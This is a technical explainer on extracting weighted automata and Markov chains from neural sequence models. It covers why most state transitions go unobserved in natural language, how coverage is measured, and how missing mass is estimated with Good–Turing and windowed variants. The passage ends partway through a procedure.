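# Missing state transitions in finite-state models extracted from neural sequence models, and generating data to reveal them

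## Turning a neural sequence model into states and transitions

A finite-state model describes a process as a small set of states and the transitions between them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have extracted such models from neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences. They group the network's many internal configurations into a few states, run text through the network, and count how often each word takes it from one state to another. The extracted model is far smaller than the network and far easier to examine, but it is incomplete because the counts cover only the transitions that the chosen text triggered. For a network that processes ordinary language, most possible transitions never occur in that text. Some researchers infer the missing transitions from the observed ones, while others write or generate new inputs to try to trigger them.

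Most of this work concerns recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time (a token is a word, a character or a fragment of a word) and carries a vector, that is, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Write $h_0$ for the vector before the first token and $x_t$ for the $t$-th token, itself converted into a vector. The network computes

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = f(h_t),$$

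where $g$ is the learned update and $f$ turns the vector into an output, for instance a probability for each of several labels. In the simplest design $g$ multiplies the old vector and the token's vector by two learned matrices, adds the results and squashes each number into a fixed range. The same $g$ applies at every step, so the network can take a sentence of any length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, describe $h_t$ as a compressed memory of all the input so far. This vector is the network's concrete state. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no single vector of this sort. At each position it computes a new representation by looking back over all the earlier tokens.

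### Why researchers want a finite-state summary

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) noted that a concrete state could already contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can read a rule off such a list, but with a few dozen states, a person can at least look up what a given word does in each of them. Finite-state models are also extracted for testing. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used the extracted states and transitions to represent the network's behaviour and measured how much of this model a set of test inputs visits, much as software engineers check which parts of a program their tests exercise.

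Unlike testing, verification must show that a property holds for every input in a given set. Checking the inputs one by one quickly becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3.2 × 10²¹ five-word sequences. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a checker that can only query the network may, in the worst case, need a number of queries proportional to the size of the set. For automata, classical algorithms can compare two machines or check a property without listing the inputs. However, a proof about an extracted automaton applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, warn that analysis of an inaccurate automaton can be an unreliable guide to the original network.

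The method goes back to work on small artificial languages. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained networks with eight state neurons to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. They divided each neuron's output range into $q$ equal intervals, which splits the state space of an $N$-neuron network into $q^N$ cells, and treated each cell as a possible state. Starting from the initial vector, they tried both symbols, recorded the cells reached, and repeated this from each new cell until no more appeared. Every state they found therefore had a transition for each symbol, although the first vector to reach a cell stood for all the others in it. Later work took two approaches. Compositional methods, as *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) defines them, collect the hidden vectors that a network produces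 on a body of input and group them into states. Pedagogical methods, such as that of Weiss and colleagues, treat the network as a black box and learn an automaton from its answers to chosen queries. Some later papers class Omlin and Giles's method as pedagogical, even though it partitions the network's own state space. Query learning gives precise results on small formal languages, but Zhang and colleagues could not scale a weighted version to two English data sets. For natural language, researchers have mostly clustered observed traces.

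### Extraction step by step

*Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the clustering approach to two classifiers, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that marks Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Both are LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that help them retain information from earlier words.

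The researcher runs a set of inputs, called the extraction data, through a trained network and records what the network computes after every token. The extraction data is often the network's own training set. The record for each input is called its trace, and it can consist of the internal vectors $h_t$ or the outputs $y_t$. Wei and colleagues record outputs, so a five-word news title yields five lists of seven probabilities. Outputs are available even when a company keeps its model's internals secret, but they discard information, since two different internal vectors can produce the same output now and respond differently to the next word. Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of trace and found that using outputs reduced the automaton's agreement with the network only modestly. The automaton predicted the same label as the network on 77% of news titles with internal vectors and 75% with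 outputs, and on 86% and 83% of the comments, respectively.

The abstraction function then assigns each recorded vector to an abstract state. Wei and colleagues use k-means clustering, which places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They chose 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments. The clustered vectors are label probabilities, so each abstract state has a readable meaning, such as "probably sport" or "undecided between business and US news". Du and colleagues instead use a grid. They compress the internal vectors to the few directions along which they vary most, then divide each direction into equal intervals. Three directions with five intervals each give 125 cells. Both methods require a judgement about the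 number of states, because too few would group vectors that behave differently and too many would leave little data for each state.

With the abstraction function fixed, every step of every trace becomes a triple: the abstract state before the token, the token, and the abstract state after it. For each token $\sigma$ the researcher collects these triples in a count matrix $C_\sigma$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of times that $\sigma$ took the network from state $i$ to state $j$. Dividing each row by its total gives the transition probabilities:

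$$E_\sigma(i,j) = \frac{C_\sigma(i,j)}{C_\sigma(i,1) + C_\sigma(i,2) + \cdots + C_\sigma(i,n)},$$

where $n$ is the number of abstract states. Wei and colleagues illustrate the step with three states and a token that the network read six times:

| State before the token | Moves to state 1 | Moves to state 2 | Moves to state 3 | Total | Transition row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 |
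| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |

The network never read this token while in state 3, so the formula divides zero by zero and leaves the third row undefined. The zeros in that row of the table are therefore no evidence about where the token leads. The zero under state 3 in the first row is weak evidence that the move is rare, because none of the four observations led there. A filled row can also be unreliable. The even split in the second row comes from only two readings of the token, and a third reading would change it to one third and two thirds.

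### Scoring a sentence with a weighted finite automaton

The transition matrices, one for each token, form the core of a weighted finite automaton. Two further parts complete it. An initial vector $I$ gives the starting weight of each state, usually 1 for a single start state and 0 for the rest. A final array $F$ gives the output attached to each state. Wei and colleagues fill $F$ with the cluster centres, while Zhang and colleagues use the share of each predicted label among the vectors in the cluster. For a sentence $w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n$ the automaton's score is the product

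$$I \cdot E_{w_1} \cdot E_{w_2} \cdots E_{w_n} \cdot F.$$

Suppose the automaton starts in state 1, so that $I = (1, 0, 0)$, and reads the token from the table. Reading the token once gives the weights (0.25, 0.75, 0). Reading it again gives (0.4375, 0.5625, 0), because each state's weight moves according to that state's row. If the three states assign the label "positive" probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the automaton's score for "positive" is 0.725 after one token and about 0.594 after two. If an earlier word had put weight on state 3, the calculation would have needed the missing row, and the researcher would have had to infer it from other rows or run more inputs to observe it.

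Multiplying the matrices accounts for every possible path through the states at once. Agarwal and colleagues write the same score as a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Their general definition allows any real weights, but in an automaton built from frequencies, each observed row sums to one, so the running vector is a probability distribution over the abstract states.

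Zhang and colleagues followed the title "recipes for health roasted leeks" through their 42-state automaton for a news classifier. After "recipes for", 89% of the weight lay on a state that leaned towards US news and business. The matrix for "health" sends 56% of that state's weight to a second state, with mixed predictions, and 42% to a third, where the label "health" has probability 0.94. After the word, the second and third states held 54% and 44% of the total weight. Once in the third state, the automaton stays there on reading "health" again. A reader can check from these few numbers whether the classifier treats the word as evidence for the health topic, and here it treats it as strong evidence.

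### Markov chains that ignore the tokens

Du and colleagues build a simpler model, a discrete-time Markov chain over the abstract states. The probability of moving from $\hat{s}$ to $\hat{s}'$ is the fraction of recorded moves out of $\hat{s}$ that lead to $\hat{s}'$, whichever token caused them. In their small example, every recorded move out of one state leads to the same neighbour, so that transition has probability 1. The four recorded moves out of that neighbour lead to four different states, so each of those transitions has probability 0.25. None of the example traces leaves state 2, so even a model that ignores tokens can have a state with no outgoing transitions.

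A chain that ignores the tokens needs less data than a weighted automaton over the same states. With 40 states, the chain has 40 rows to estimate, whereas the automaton has 40 rows for every word in the vocabulary. However, the chain merges transitions that the network distinguishes by token. Suppose "great" always moves a film classifier from its neutral state to its positive one, and "awful" always moves it to the negative one. A chain fitted to equal numbers of both gives an even chance of either transition, so it cannot predict the label of a new sentence from its words.

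An extracted finite-state model can be used to describe and compare traces that the network has already produced. Du and colleagues ran two spoken sentences through a speech recogniser, one about a book on science and the other about a book on literature. Of the abstract states that appeared in either trace, 71% appeared in both, as did 64% of the abstract transitions.

Token-free chains are still in use. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits them to language-model agents that carry out tasks by reasoning and calling tools. It converts each step of a run into a vector, clusters the vectors into states with labels such as "plan" or "tool result", and counts the transitions between states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests state abstractions of transformer activations against hidden Markov models, artificial processes whose true states and transition probabilities the experimenter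 knows. It concludes that the abstraction can provide some evidence about transitions, but that the tests do not support describing the transformer's full computation as a simple Markov process.

### Measuring agreement with the network

Wei and colleagues judge an extracted automaton by two measures. The consistency rate is the share of test inputs on which automaton and network predict the same label:

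$$CR = \frac{\left|\{w \in D_{test} : \arg\max_i A(w)[i] = \arg\max_i R(w)[i]\}\right|}{|D_{test}|}.$$

Here $A(w)[i]$ and $R(w)[i]$ are the scores that the automaton and the recurrent network give to label $i$ on input $w$. The measure shows how closely the automaton matches the network, not how often it is correct. The news classifier was right on 81% of its test titles, so an automaton with a perfect consistency rate would reproduce the classifier's errors on the other 19%.

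The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full probability distributions:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( A(w)[i] \log \frac{2A(w)[i]}{A(w)[i]+R(w)[i]} + R(w)[i] \log \frac{2R(w)[i]}{A(w)[i]+R(w)[i]} \right).$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches about 0.69 when they have no label in common. It can disagree with the consistency rate. If the network gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the automaton gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the predictions match, but the divergence is about 0.063. If the network gives 0.52 and 0.48 and the automaton gives 0.48 and 0.52, the predictions differ, but the divergence is below 0.001. When Wei and colleagues adjusted their news automaton to stay in its current state more often, the consistency rate rose from 0.80 to 0.82 while the divergence worsened from 0.10 to 0.13. They treat the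 consistency rate as the main measure because they care mostly about predicted labels. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported only the consistency rate. Both measures summarise performance over a test set, so a badly wrong row that few test sentences use will hardly change either.

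### More inputs, same network

In machine learning, data augmentation usually means enlarging the training set so that the network learns better. In extraction, it means running more inputs through an already trained network. Wei and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, stating that they add sentences to improve the automaton and do not retrain the network. A new sentence can add to the counts, and it can shift the boundaries of the abstract states if the researcher repeats the clustering, but it cannot change how the network responds to any input.

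In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract machines that rewrite one string as another, such as a verb as its inflected form, because these machines are efficient enough to run in phone keyboards. They feed the trained network synthetic strings as well as its training strings. They explain that a recurrent network produces some output for any string, but a finite-state machine can process only strings for which it has a complete chain of transitions, and the training strings alone are very unlikely to show every transition. The synthetic strings need no human labels because the network's outputs serve as labels.

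## Why most possible transitions are never observed

When a network reads ordinary language, most of the transition rows counted from its traces are empty. Wei and colleagues call an empty row a missing row. In 2022 they introduced the term transition sparsity for the wider problem of many rows being empty or based on very few observations. A row can be empty because the token is rare, because the network rarely enters the state, because the token seldom arrives while the network is in that state, or because no input can make the token arrive in that state.

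### Four reasons for an empty row

Suppose the extraction data contains $N$ tokens. Write $p(\sigma)$ for the share of them that are the token $\sigma$, and $p(i)$ for the share of steps at which the network is in abstract state $i$ just before it reads a token. The expected number of observations in row $i$ of the matrix for $\sigma$ is

$$N \cdot p(i) \cdot p(\sigma) \cdot r(i,\sigma).$$

The last factor, $r$, compares how often the token arrives in that state with how often it would by chance. It equals 1 if the two rates are the same, falls below 1 if the token arrives less often, and equals 0 if it never can. Suppose a word occurs ten times in 100,000 tokens and a state accounts for 1% of the steps. If $r$ is 1, the word is expected to arrive in that state 0.1 times, and the chance that this transition is never observed is about 90%.

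Rare tokens cause a large part of the sparsity in natural language, because a vocabulary consists mostly of rare words. A word in a new sentence may not appear in the extraction data at all, in which case no transitions on it are observed from any state. Zhang and colleagues describe this as very common in language tasks.

Networks also visit their abstract states very unevenly. Du and colleagues divided the vectors of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an open-source speech recogniser, into 595 abstract states. One hundred test recordings reached 68% of these states, which held 99.7% of the distinct vectors from the training data. The other 190 or so states held the remaining 0.3%, so any estimate of the transitions out of them is based on little data.

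A state and a token can both be common but rarely occur together. The news automaton of Wei and colleagues has a separate start state, which it occupies only before the first word of a title. This state accounts for roughly a tenth of all steps in the about 20,000 training titles. The word "of" is also common, but few titles begin with it. Subject matter has a similar effect. A state that means "almost certainly health" will rarely precede the word "touchdown", however often each occurs.

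Impossible combinations are harder to identify. A recurrent classifier accepts any token after any prefix, so once a prefix has brought the network into a state, a researcher can append any word and observe the result. A missing row is therefore impossible to fill only if no input reaches the state or if the task restricts which inputs count as valid. Within a filled row, however, individual zeros can be correct. If the network always moves from state 1 to state 2 on a given word, more data should not change the zeros for the other destination states.

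Grids produce many states that may be unreachable by any input. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, points out that a grid divides the whole space evenly even when the network's vectors crowd into a few regions. Many cells are then empty because no recorded vector falls in them. An empty cell may still be reachable. Du and colleagues ran adversarial images, which carry small alterations chosen to make the network err, through a classifier of handwritten digits. The images reached 1.5% of the empty cells within three grid steps of the region visited in training.

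The count matrices help separate these cases. A low total for a token across all states points to a rare token, and a low total for a state across all tokens points to a rarely visited state. If both totals are high and the row for that pair is still empty, the researcher cannot tell from the counts whether the combination is unlikely or impossible, and has to try to produce it.

### The typical word occurs about twice

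Wei and colleagues estimate how rare the typical word is from Zipf's law, an empirical regularity of language. It holds that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. Let the data contain $N$ words in total and $m$ different words, and let $t_i$ be the number of occurrences of the $i$-th most common word. Then $t_i = C/i$ for some constant $C$. The occurrences must add up to $N$, so

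$$C\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{m}\right) = N.$$

For large $m$ the sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of $m$, which gives

$$t_i \approx \frac{N}{i \,\ln m}.$$

The median word has rank $m/2$, and therefore occurs about

$$t_{m/2} \approx \frac{2N}{m \,\ln m}$$

times. The news data has $m = 20{,}317$ and $N = 205{,}927$. Since $\ln 20{,}317$ is about 9.92, the median comes to 411,854 divided by about 201,500, or 2.04. Half the words in the vocabulary therefore occur about twice or less. With 40 abstract states, a word that occurs twice leaves at least 38 of its 40 rows empty.

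The derivation assumes that frequency falls exactly as one over rank, which is only roughly true of real texts. It also treats counts as a smooth curve, although they are whole numbers and many rare words have the same count. Replacing the sum by $\ln m$ leaves out a constant of about 0.58, and including it makes the median 1.93. The size of the vocabulary also depends on how a researcher prepares the text. Zhang and colleagues counted 17,317 different words in the same news collection, which would make the median 2.4 if the total were unchanged. None of these corrections changes the conclusion that the typical word provides only a handful of observations.

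By the same law, the rarer half of the news vocabulary supplies only about 7% of the tokens. But a title has about ten words, so if these rare words were scattered independently, about half of all titles would contain at least one. An automaton would therefore encounter them even if it were run only on typical titles.

### More rows than observations

An automaton with 40 states and 20,317 words has 812,680 transition rows, not counting the start state. Each token the network reads adds one observation to one row. The 205,927 tokens can therefore fill at most 25.3% of the rows, and only if each token falls in a different row.

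The data cannot reach even that figure, because common words occur more often than they have rows to fill. By the Zipf estimate, the most frequent word occurs about 20,800 times but has only 40 rows. Only about 520 words occur 40 times or more. If each of them filled all its rows, and every occurrence of every rarer word fell in a different row, the data would fill about 97,000 rows, or 12%. But words also repeat rows by chance, so if all 40 states were equally likely before every word, about 10% of the rows would have at least one observation. Actual state visits are uneven, so the true share is probably lower.

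Automata for formal languages have far fewer rows. With an alphabet of two symbols, 40 states would need only 80 rows, and 205,927 observations would provide an average of about 2,600 per row. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 13 data sets with alphabets of 2 to 60 symbols, and the extracted automata had 126 states on average. An automaton with 126 states and the largest alphabet would have only 7,560 rows, under 1% of the number in the news automaton. Wei and colleagues regard missing rows as uncommon in formal languages and frequent in natural ones. Rows can still be missing for a formal language, for instance where its grammar forbids a symbol or where the network seldom enters a state.

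### Finer states, emptier models

A researcher can choose the number of states but not the vocabulary of a language. Du and colleagues counted states and transitions under 13 grids for each of four networks. The table shows some of their counts for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and for MNIST-LSTM, the handwritten-digit classifier. A 3 × 10 grid has ten intervals in each of three directions. These finite-state models don't distinguish transitions by token, so the number of possible transitions is the square of the number of states.

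| Network | Grid | States | Observed transitions | Possible transitions | Share observed | Observed transitions per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 2 × 5 | 26 | 187 | 676 | 28% | 7.2 |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 3 × 10 | 595 | 13,643 | 354,025 | 3.9% | 22.9 |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 3 × 20 | 3,811 | 179,925 | 14.5 million | 1.2% | 47.2 |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 6 × 40 | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 250 trillion | 0.000015% | 2.4 |
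| MNIST-LSTM | 2 × 5 | 28 | 162 | 784 | 21% | 5.8 |
| MNIST-LSTM | 3 × 10 | 632 | 6,186 | 399,424 | 1.5% | 9.8 |
| MNIST-LSTM | 3 × 80 | 78,259 | 200,567 | 6.1 billion | 0.0033% | 2.6 |
| MNIST-LSTM | 6 × 40 | 194,765 | 213,978 | 38 billion | 0.00056% | 1.1 |

The share of possible transitions observed can be low even when data is plentiful. DeepSpeech's training traces, which came from 193,284 recordings, contain at least 38.3 million steps, because the finest grid separated that many different transitions in them. The coarsest grid has only 676 possible transitions, an average of more than 56,000 steps for each, yet 489 of them never occurred. Too little data can hardly explain most of these missing transitions. Presumably the network's vector seldom moves from one end of its range to the other in one short slice of audio. The finest grid, by contrast, has millions of possible transitions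 for every observed one, so a missing transition there is almost no evidence about the network.

The finest model of MNIST-LSTM has 1.1 observed transitions per state, so it is close to a list of the data it was built from. If every cell were so small that it held a single recorded vector, each trace would become a separate chain of states. Each state except the last would have one successor, and the frequency formula would assign that transition a probability of 1 on the basis of one image. Such a model could reproduce the traces it was built from, but it would have no estimate for a new image whose vectors fell in neighbouring cells.

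Du and colleagues also found that a finer grid did not always work better. They tried to detect adversarial recordings by comparing the abstract states that a recording visits with those visited by clean recordings of the same words. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. For DeepSpeech, the coarsest grid scored 50%, the 3 × 10 grid 89%, and the finest grid 50% again. On the finest grid, even two normal recordings of the same sentence probably share too few cells for the comparison to work. For MNIST-LSTM and one type of attack, however, the 3 × 80 grid did best, at 97%, so the right grid depends on the network and the purpose.

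### Accuracy as the number of clusters rises

Wei and colleagues (2023) extracted automata with a matrix for each word from their two text classifiers, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 clusters. They handled missing rows with either null filling, which leaves the row as zeros, or uniform filling, which makes every next state equally likely. With both methods, performance fell consistently as the number of clusters, and so of states, rose. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to transition sparsity. At 40 clusters, the news automaton matched the network's label on 26% of titles with null filling and 60% with uniform filling.

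The number of rows explains the direction of this result. Going from 10 clusters to 50 raises the number of rows in the news automaton from about 203,000 to just over a million, while the number of observations stays the same. Under Zipf's law, the data could fill at most about 34% of the rows with 10 clusters, but only about 10% with 50.

Missing transitions affect null filling most because an automaton multiplies its matrices along the sentence. Once all the weight is on a state whose row is missing and filled with zeros, the score is zero whatever words follow. In a simplified case where all the weight sits on one state at a time and the required row exists nine times in ten, a ten-word title would keep its weight only 35% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that null filling gave most sentences a weight of zero.

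### What coarse states merge

Using coarser states leaves fewer transitions unobserved, but it also pools observations from situations that the network may treat differently. In the extreme case, an automaton with a single state has an observed transition for every word in the data, but every transition leads back to that state, so the automaton gives the same prediction for every sentence.

Probability theory has an exact condition for when pooling does no harm, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a work on multi-stage processes and reasoning in language models, credits to Kemeny and Snell (1960). Let $\phi$ be the abstraction function. The condition, called lumpability, requires that any two concrete states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group have the same probability of moving to each abstract state $z$:

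$$P(\phi(S_{t+1}) = z \mid S_t = s) = P(\phi(S_{t+1}) = z \mid S_t = s').$$

*The Critical Horizon* adds that one can always satisfy the condition by using more abstract states, which is exactly what makes the counts sparse.

For a trained recurrent network that reads a known token, the condition becomes stricter and simpler because the network's update is deterministic. The same vector and token always lead to the same next vector, so all vectors in an abstract state would have to move to the same next state on that token. A single observation would then fill the row correctly, with a 1 in one column and zeros elsewhere. Real rows rarely have this form. In the news automaton of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the word "health" splits one state's weight mainly between two others, so that state must contain vectors that move to different next states on that word.

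Finer states can recover such differences if there is enough data. To retain some history, Zhang and colleagues redefined each state as a pair of the current abstract state and the one before it. On ten data sets with alphabets of 4 to 60 symbols, this raised the average consistency rate from 0.75 to 0.83 and the average extraction time from 54 to 342 seconds. They did not report the same test on news titles, where pairs of 42 states would allow up to 1,764 combined states and more than 30 million transition rows.

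Zhang and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the number of clusters. For the news classifier, the researcher records the two most probable labels, in order, after each token, and sets the number of clusters to the number of different pairs that occur. Seven labels allow 42 ordered pairs, which matches the 42 states of their automaton. The rule bases the number of states on the network's decisions, not on how many observations each row will receive, so a data set half the size could produce the same 42 states with far emptier matrices.

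*LUNA* compared clusters with grids on language models and found that clustering usually gave smaller models and left fewer test states and transitions unseen, but grids often preserved the statistical pattern of the transitions better. K-means avoids void cells because it creates states only where there are vectors. Keeping more directions usually reduced the number of unseen states and transitions, but it also made a vector's abstract state more sensitive to small disturbances.

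In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) used coarse states to detect harmful prompts and replies in language models of about seven billion parameters, and tried to control what those states merge. They considered a separate transition matrix for each token infeasible with these models' large vocabularies, so they ignored the tokens and used between 8 and 64 states. Their default of 32 states gives 1,024 possible transitions, whereas separate matrices for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have more than a million rows in total. Before clustering, they projected the network's vectors onto a few directions that best separate harmful from harmless text. The states therefore keep distinctions that matter for safety and merge most others, so the transitions describe only that aspect of the network's behaviour.

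## Measuring coverage and estimating what is missing

Before adding inputs to an extraction, a researcher needs to know how much of the network's behaviour the existing inputs have reached. Coverage compares the transitions made on a set of inputs with those that occurred in training, rather than with all conceivable transitions, because nobody knows how many of those the network can make. Missing mass is the probability that a new step will make a transition the data does not contain.

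### Coverage relative to training

Du and colleagues define several kinds of coverage for their token-free models. Let $\delta_{train}$ be the set of abstract transitions in the training traces and $\delta_{test}$ the set in the traces of some test inputs. Basic transition coverage is

$$\text{BTCov} = \frac{|\delta_{test} \cap \delta_{train}|}{|\delta_{train}|}.$$

Basic coverage is the share of the transitions seen in training that a test set also triggers. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1 on the 3 × 10 grid, a test set that triggered all 13,643 of these transitions would score 100%, although 96% of the possible transitions would still be unobserved. Test transitions that never occurred in training do not change the score, so a researcher who wants to fill gaps in the extracted model has to count them separately.

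Weighted transition coverage gives each transition $t$ a weight $w(t)$, so that common transitions count for more:

$$\text{WTCov} = \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \delta_{test} \cap \delta_{train}} w(t)}{\sum_{t \,\in\, \delta_{train}} w(t)}.$$

The rest of this section takes the default weight $w(t)$ to be the share of all training steps that made transition $t$, because the figures Du and colleagues report make sense only under that definition. They describe the weight as the probability of the transition given the state it leaves. The weights out of each state would then add up to 1, and a test set could hardly score higher than the share of states it visits, but their test recordings visited 67.9% of the states and scored 95.5%.

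Boundary coverage deals with states that training never reached. Let $B_n$ be the set of empty grid cells that lie at most $n$ steps from a visited cell, where a step moves one interval along one direction. If $S_{test}$ is the set of cells that the test inputs visit, then

$$n\text{-SBCov} = \frac{|S_{test} \cap B_n|}{|B_n|}.$$

This measure rewards new behaviour only when it reaches a new state. None of the three measures rewards a new transition between two known states, which is the most common kind of gap in an extracted model.

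The closest measure to a count of missing rows is input space coverage, from *Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same group. *Deep Cruiser* groups the inputs as well as the states, and records which input groups the network has read in each state. Each pair of a state and an input group corresponds to one transition row. Input space coverage is the number of distinct pairs in the test data divided by the number in the training data. As written, the numerator also counts pairs that appear only in the test data, so the ratio could exceed 1. In its experiments, *Deep Cruiser* used only state coverage and left the other measures for later work.

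### What 100 recordings reach

Du and colleagues measured coverage for 100 test recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribes without error. They then added 1,100 copies with slight changes, such as a different speed or volume, filtered frequencies or added noise. Separately, they added 1,100 adversarial copies to the original 100 recordings. They altered each adversarial copy imperceptibly so that the network would transcribe it as one of 11 chosen commands.

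| Grid | Recordings | States covered | Transitions covered | Transitions covered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 100 originals | 67.9% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| 3 × 10 | with perturbed copies | 74.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |
| 3 × 10 | with adversarial copies | 74.1% | 44.0% | 98.6% |
| 6 × 10 | 100 originals | 13.7% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| 6 × 10 | with perturbed copies | 26.0% | 3.4% | 49.4% |
| 6 × 10 | with adversarial copies | 35.4% | 6.4% | 53.0% |
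| 6 × 20 | 100 originals | 1.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 6 × 20 | with perturbed copies | 7.2% | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 6 × 20 | with adversarial copies | 13.9% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

On the 3 × 10 grid, the original recordings triggered about 3,200 of the 13,643 training transitions, and these accounted for 95.5% of the training steps. The other 10,400 or so accounted for 4.5%, so a covered transition was on average about 70 times as common in training as an uncovered one. Coverage weighted by training frequency, here 95.5%, is the more relevant measure for predicting what the network does with typical speech, and by that measure 100 recordings are nearly enough. It is misleading for finding unusual behaviour, because a test set can score above 95% while missing three quarters of the transitions.

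The low figures on the finer grids reflect the number of recordings more than the network. The 6 × 20 model has about 23 million observed transitions, so a hundred recordings of 200 steps each could cover at most 0.09% of them, even if every step triggered a different one. Coverage percentages are therefore not comparable across different grids or across test sets of different sizes.

The altered recordings raised basic coverage on the 3 × 10 grid from 23.5% to 37.9% or 44.0%, but they also made the test set twelve times as large. Du and colleagues did not report the coverage of 1,100 additional ordinary recordings, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the alterations. Comparing perturbed with adversarial copies is fairer, because there were equally many of each. On the 3 × 10 grid, the perturbed and adversarial copies reached almost the same share of states, but the adversarial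 copies reached about 830 more transitions. These transitions must have been rare, since the weighted coverage was no higher. Du and colleagues suggest that adversarial copies score higher because the network makes more errors when transcribing them.

Neither the perturbed nor the adversarial recordings took the speech recogniser far outside the states it had visited in training. Boundary coverage within three steps was 0.0% on all three grids for the original and perturbed recordings, and at most 0.2% for the adversarial ones. For MNIST-LSTM, the digit classifier, 10,000 adversarial images raised basic transition coverage on the 3 × 10 grid from 15.1% to 60.3%, and weighted coverage from 77.8% to 95.0%. In both networks, then, the altered inputs raised these scores mostly by triggering rare behaviour that had already occurred in training.

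### The probability of meeting something new

Weighted coverage cannot give any weight to a transition that never occurred in training. Missing mass does this for all the unseen transitions together. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, define it for a sequence $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ as

$$M = \sum_{x} \pi_x \cdot \mathbb{1}\{x \notin \{X_1, \ldots, X_n\}\},$$

where $\pi_x$ is the long-run share of steps at which item $x$ occurs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if $x$ is absent from the data and 0 otherwise. The items can be words, abstract transitions, or pairs of a state and a token. In the last case, $M$ is the probability that a new step will need a missing row.

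Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the $\pi_x$ of unseen items are unknown. The standard estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also carries Alan Turing's name, needs only the number of items that occur exactly once, $\phi_1$:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\phi_1}{n}.$$

Suppose ten steps make the transitions A, B, A, C, A, D, B, A, E, A. Transitions C, D and E occur once each, so the estimate of the missing mass is 3/10. The reasoning is to leave out each step in turn and treat it as the next, unseen one. When the step that made C, D or E is left out, its transition doesn't occur among the other nine, so it would have been new in three of the ten cases. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) derives the estimate from this leave-one-out argument. It obtains the same error bound for the missing mass within any fixed category of items,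 so a researcher could separately estimate how much is missing among, say, the transitions out of one abstract state.

Missing mass can be much smaller than the share of empty rows. The news data of Wei and colleagues has 205,927 tokens and 40 states. If every state is again equally likely before every word, a word that occurs $t$ times produces about $t\,e^{-t/40}$ pairs of state and word that occur exactly once. Summing over the vocabulary with Zipf's law gives about 65,000 such pairs, and dividing by the number of tokens gives an estimated missing mass of about 32%. Roughly 90% of the rows would be empty, but only about three words in a ten-word title would need one of them, because titles mostly consist of common words. Real state visits are uneven and depend on the word, so the true figure will differ. A researcher can obtain it by counting the pairs that occur once in the actual traces.

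### When successive states depend on each other

The leave-one-out argument assumes that each step is an independent draw. In a trace, each state depends on the one before it, and Pananjady and colleagues show that this dependence can make the estimate badly wrong. Their example is a "sticky" Markov chain, which stays in its current state with probability $1-p$ and otherwise draws its next state from the long-run distribution.

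Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states, $p$ is 1/4 and the chain runs for 1,000 steps. It makes about 250 draws and visits about 250 different states, so the missing mass is about 97.5%. But a state occurs exactly once only if the chain draws both just before and just after that step, which has probability 1/16, so the Good–Turing estimate is about 6%. The estimate is too low because removing one copy of a state usually leaves another right next to it, so the removed step counts as already seen when it should count as new. Longer sequences do not fix the problem if the number of states grows with them. Pananjady and colleagues prove that, for $p$ up to 1/4 and enough states, the average error stays above one half at any length.

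A speech recogniser may well behave like this, because successive slices of audio are similar and the network presumably stays in one abstract state for several steps. Pananjady and colleagues' replacement, the windowed Good–Turing estimator or WingIt, removes the neighbours of a step along with the step itself:

1. Choose a window size $\tau$.
2. For each position $i$, set aside every position less than $\tau$ steps away from $i$, including $i$ itself.
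3. Score 1 if the item at position $i$ occurs nowhere in the remaining sequence, and 0 if it does.
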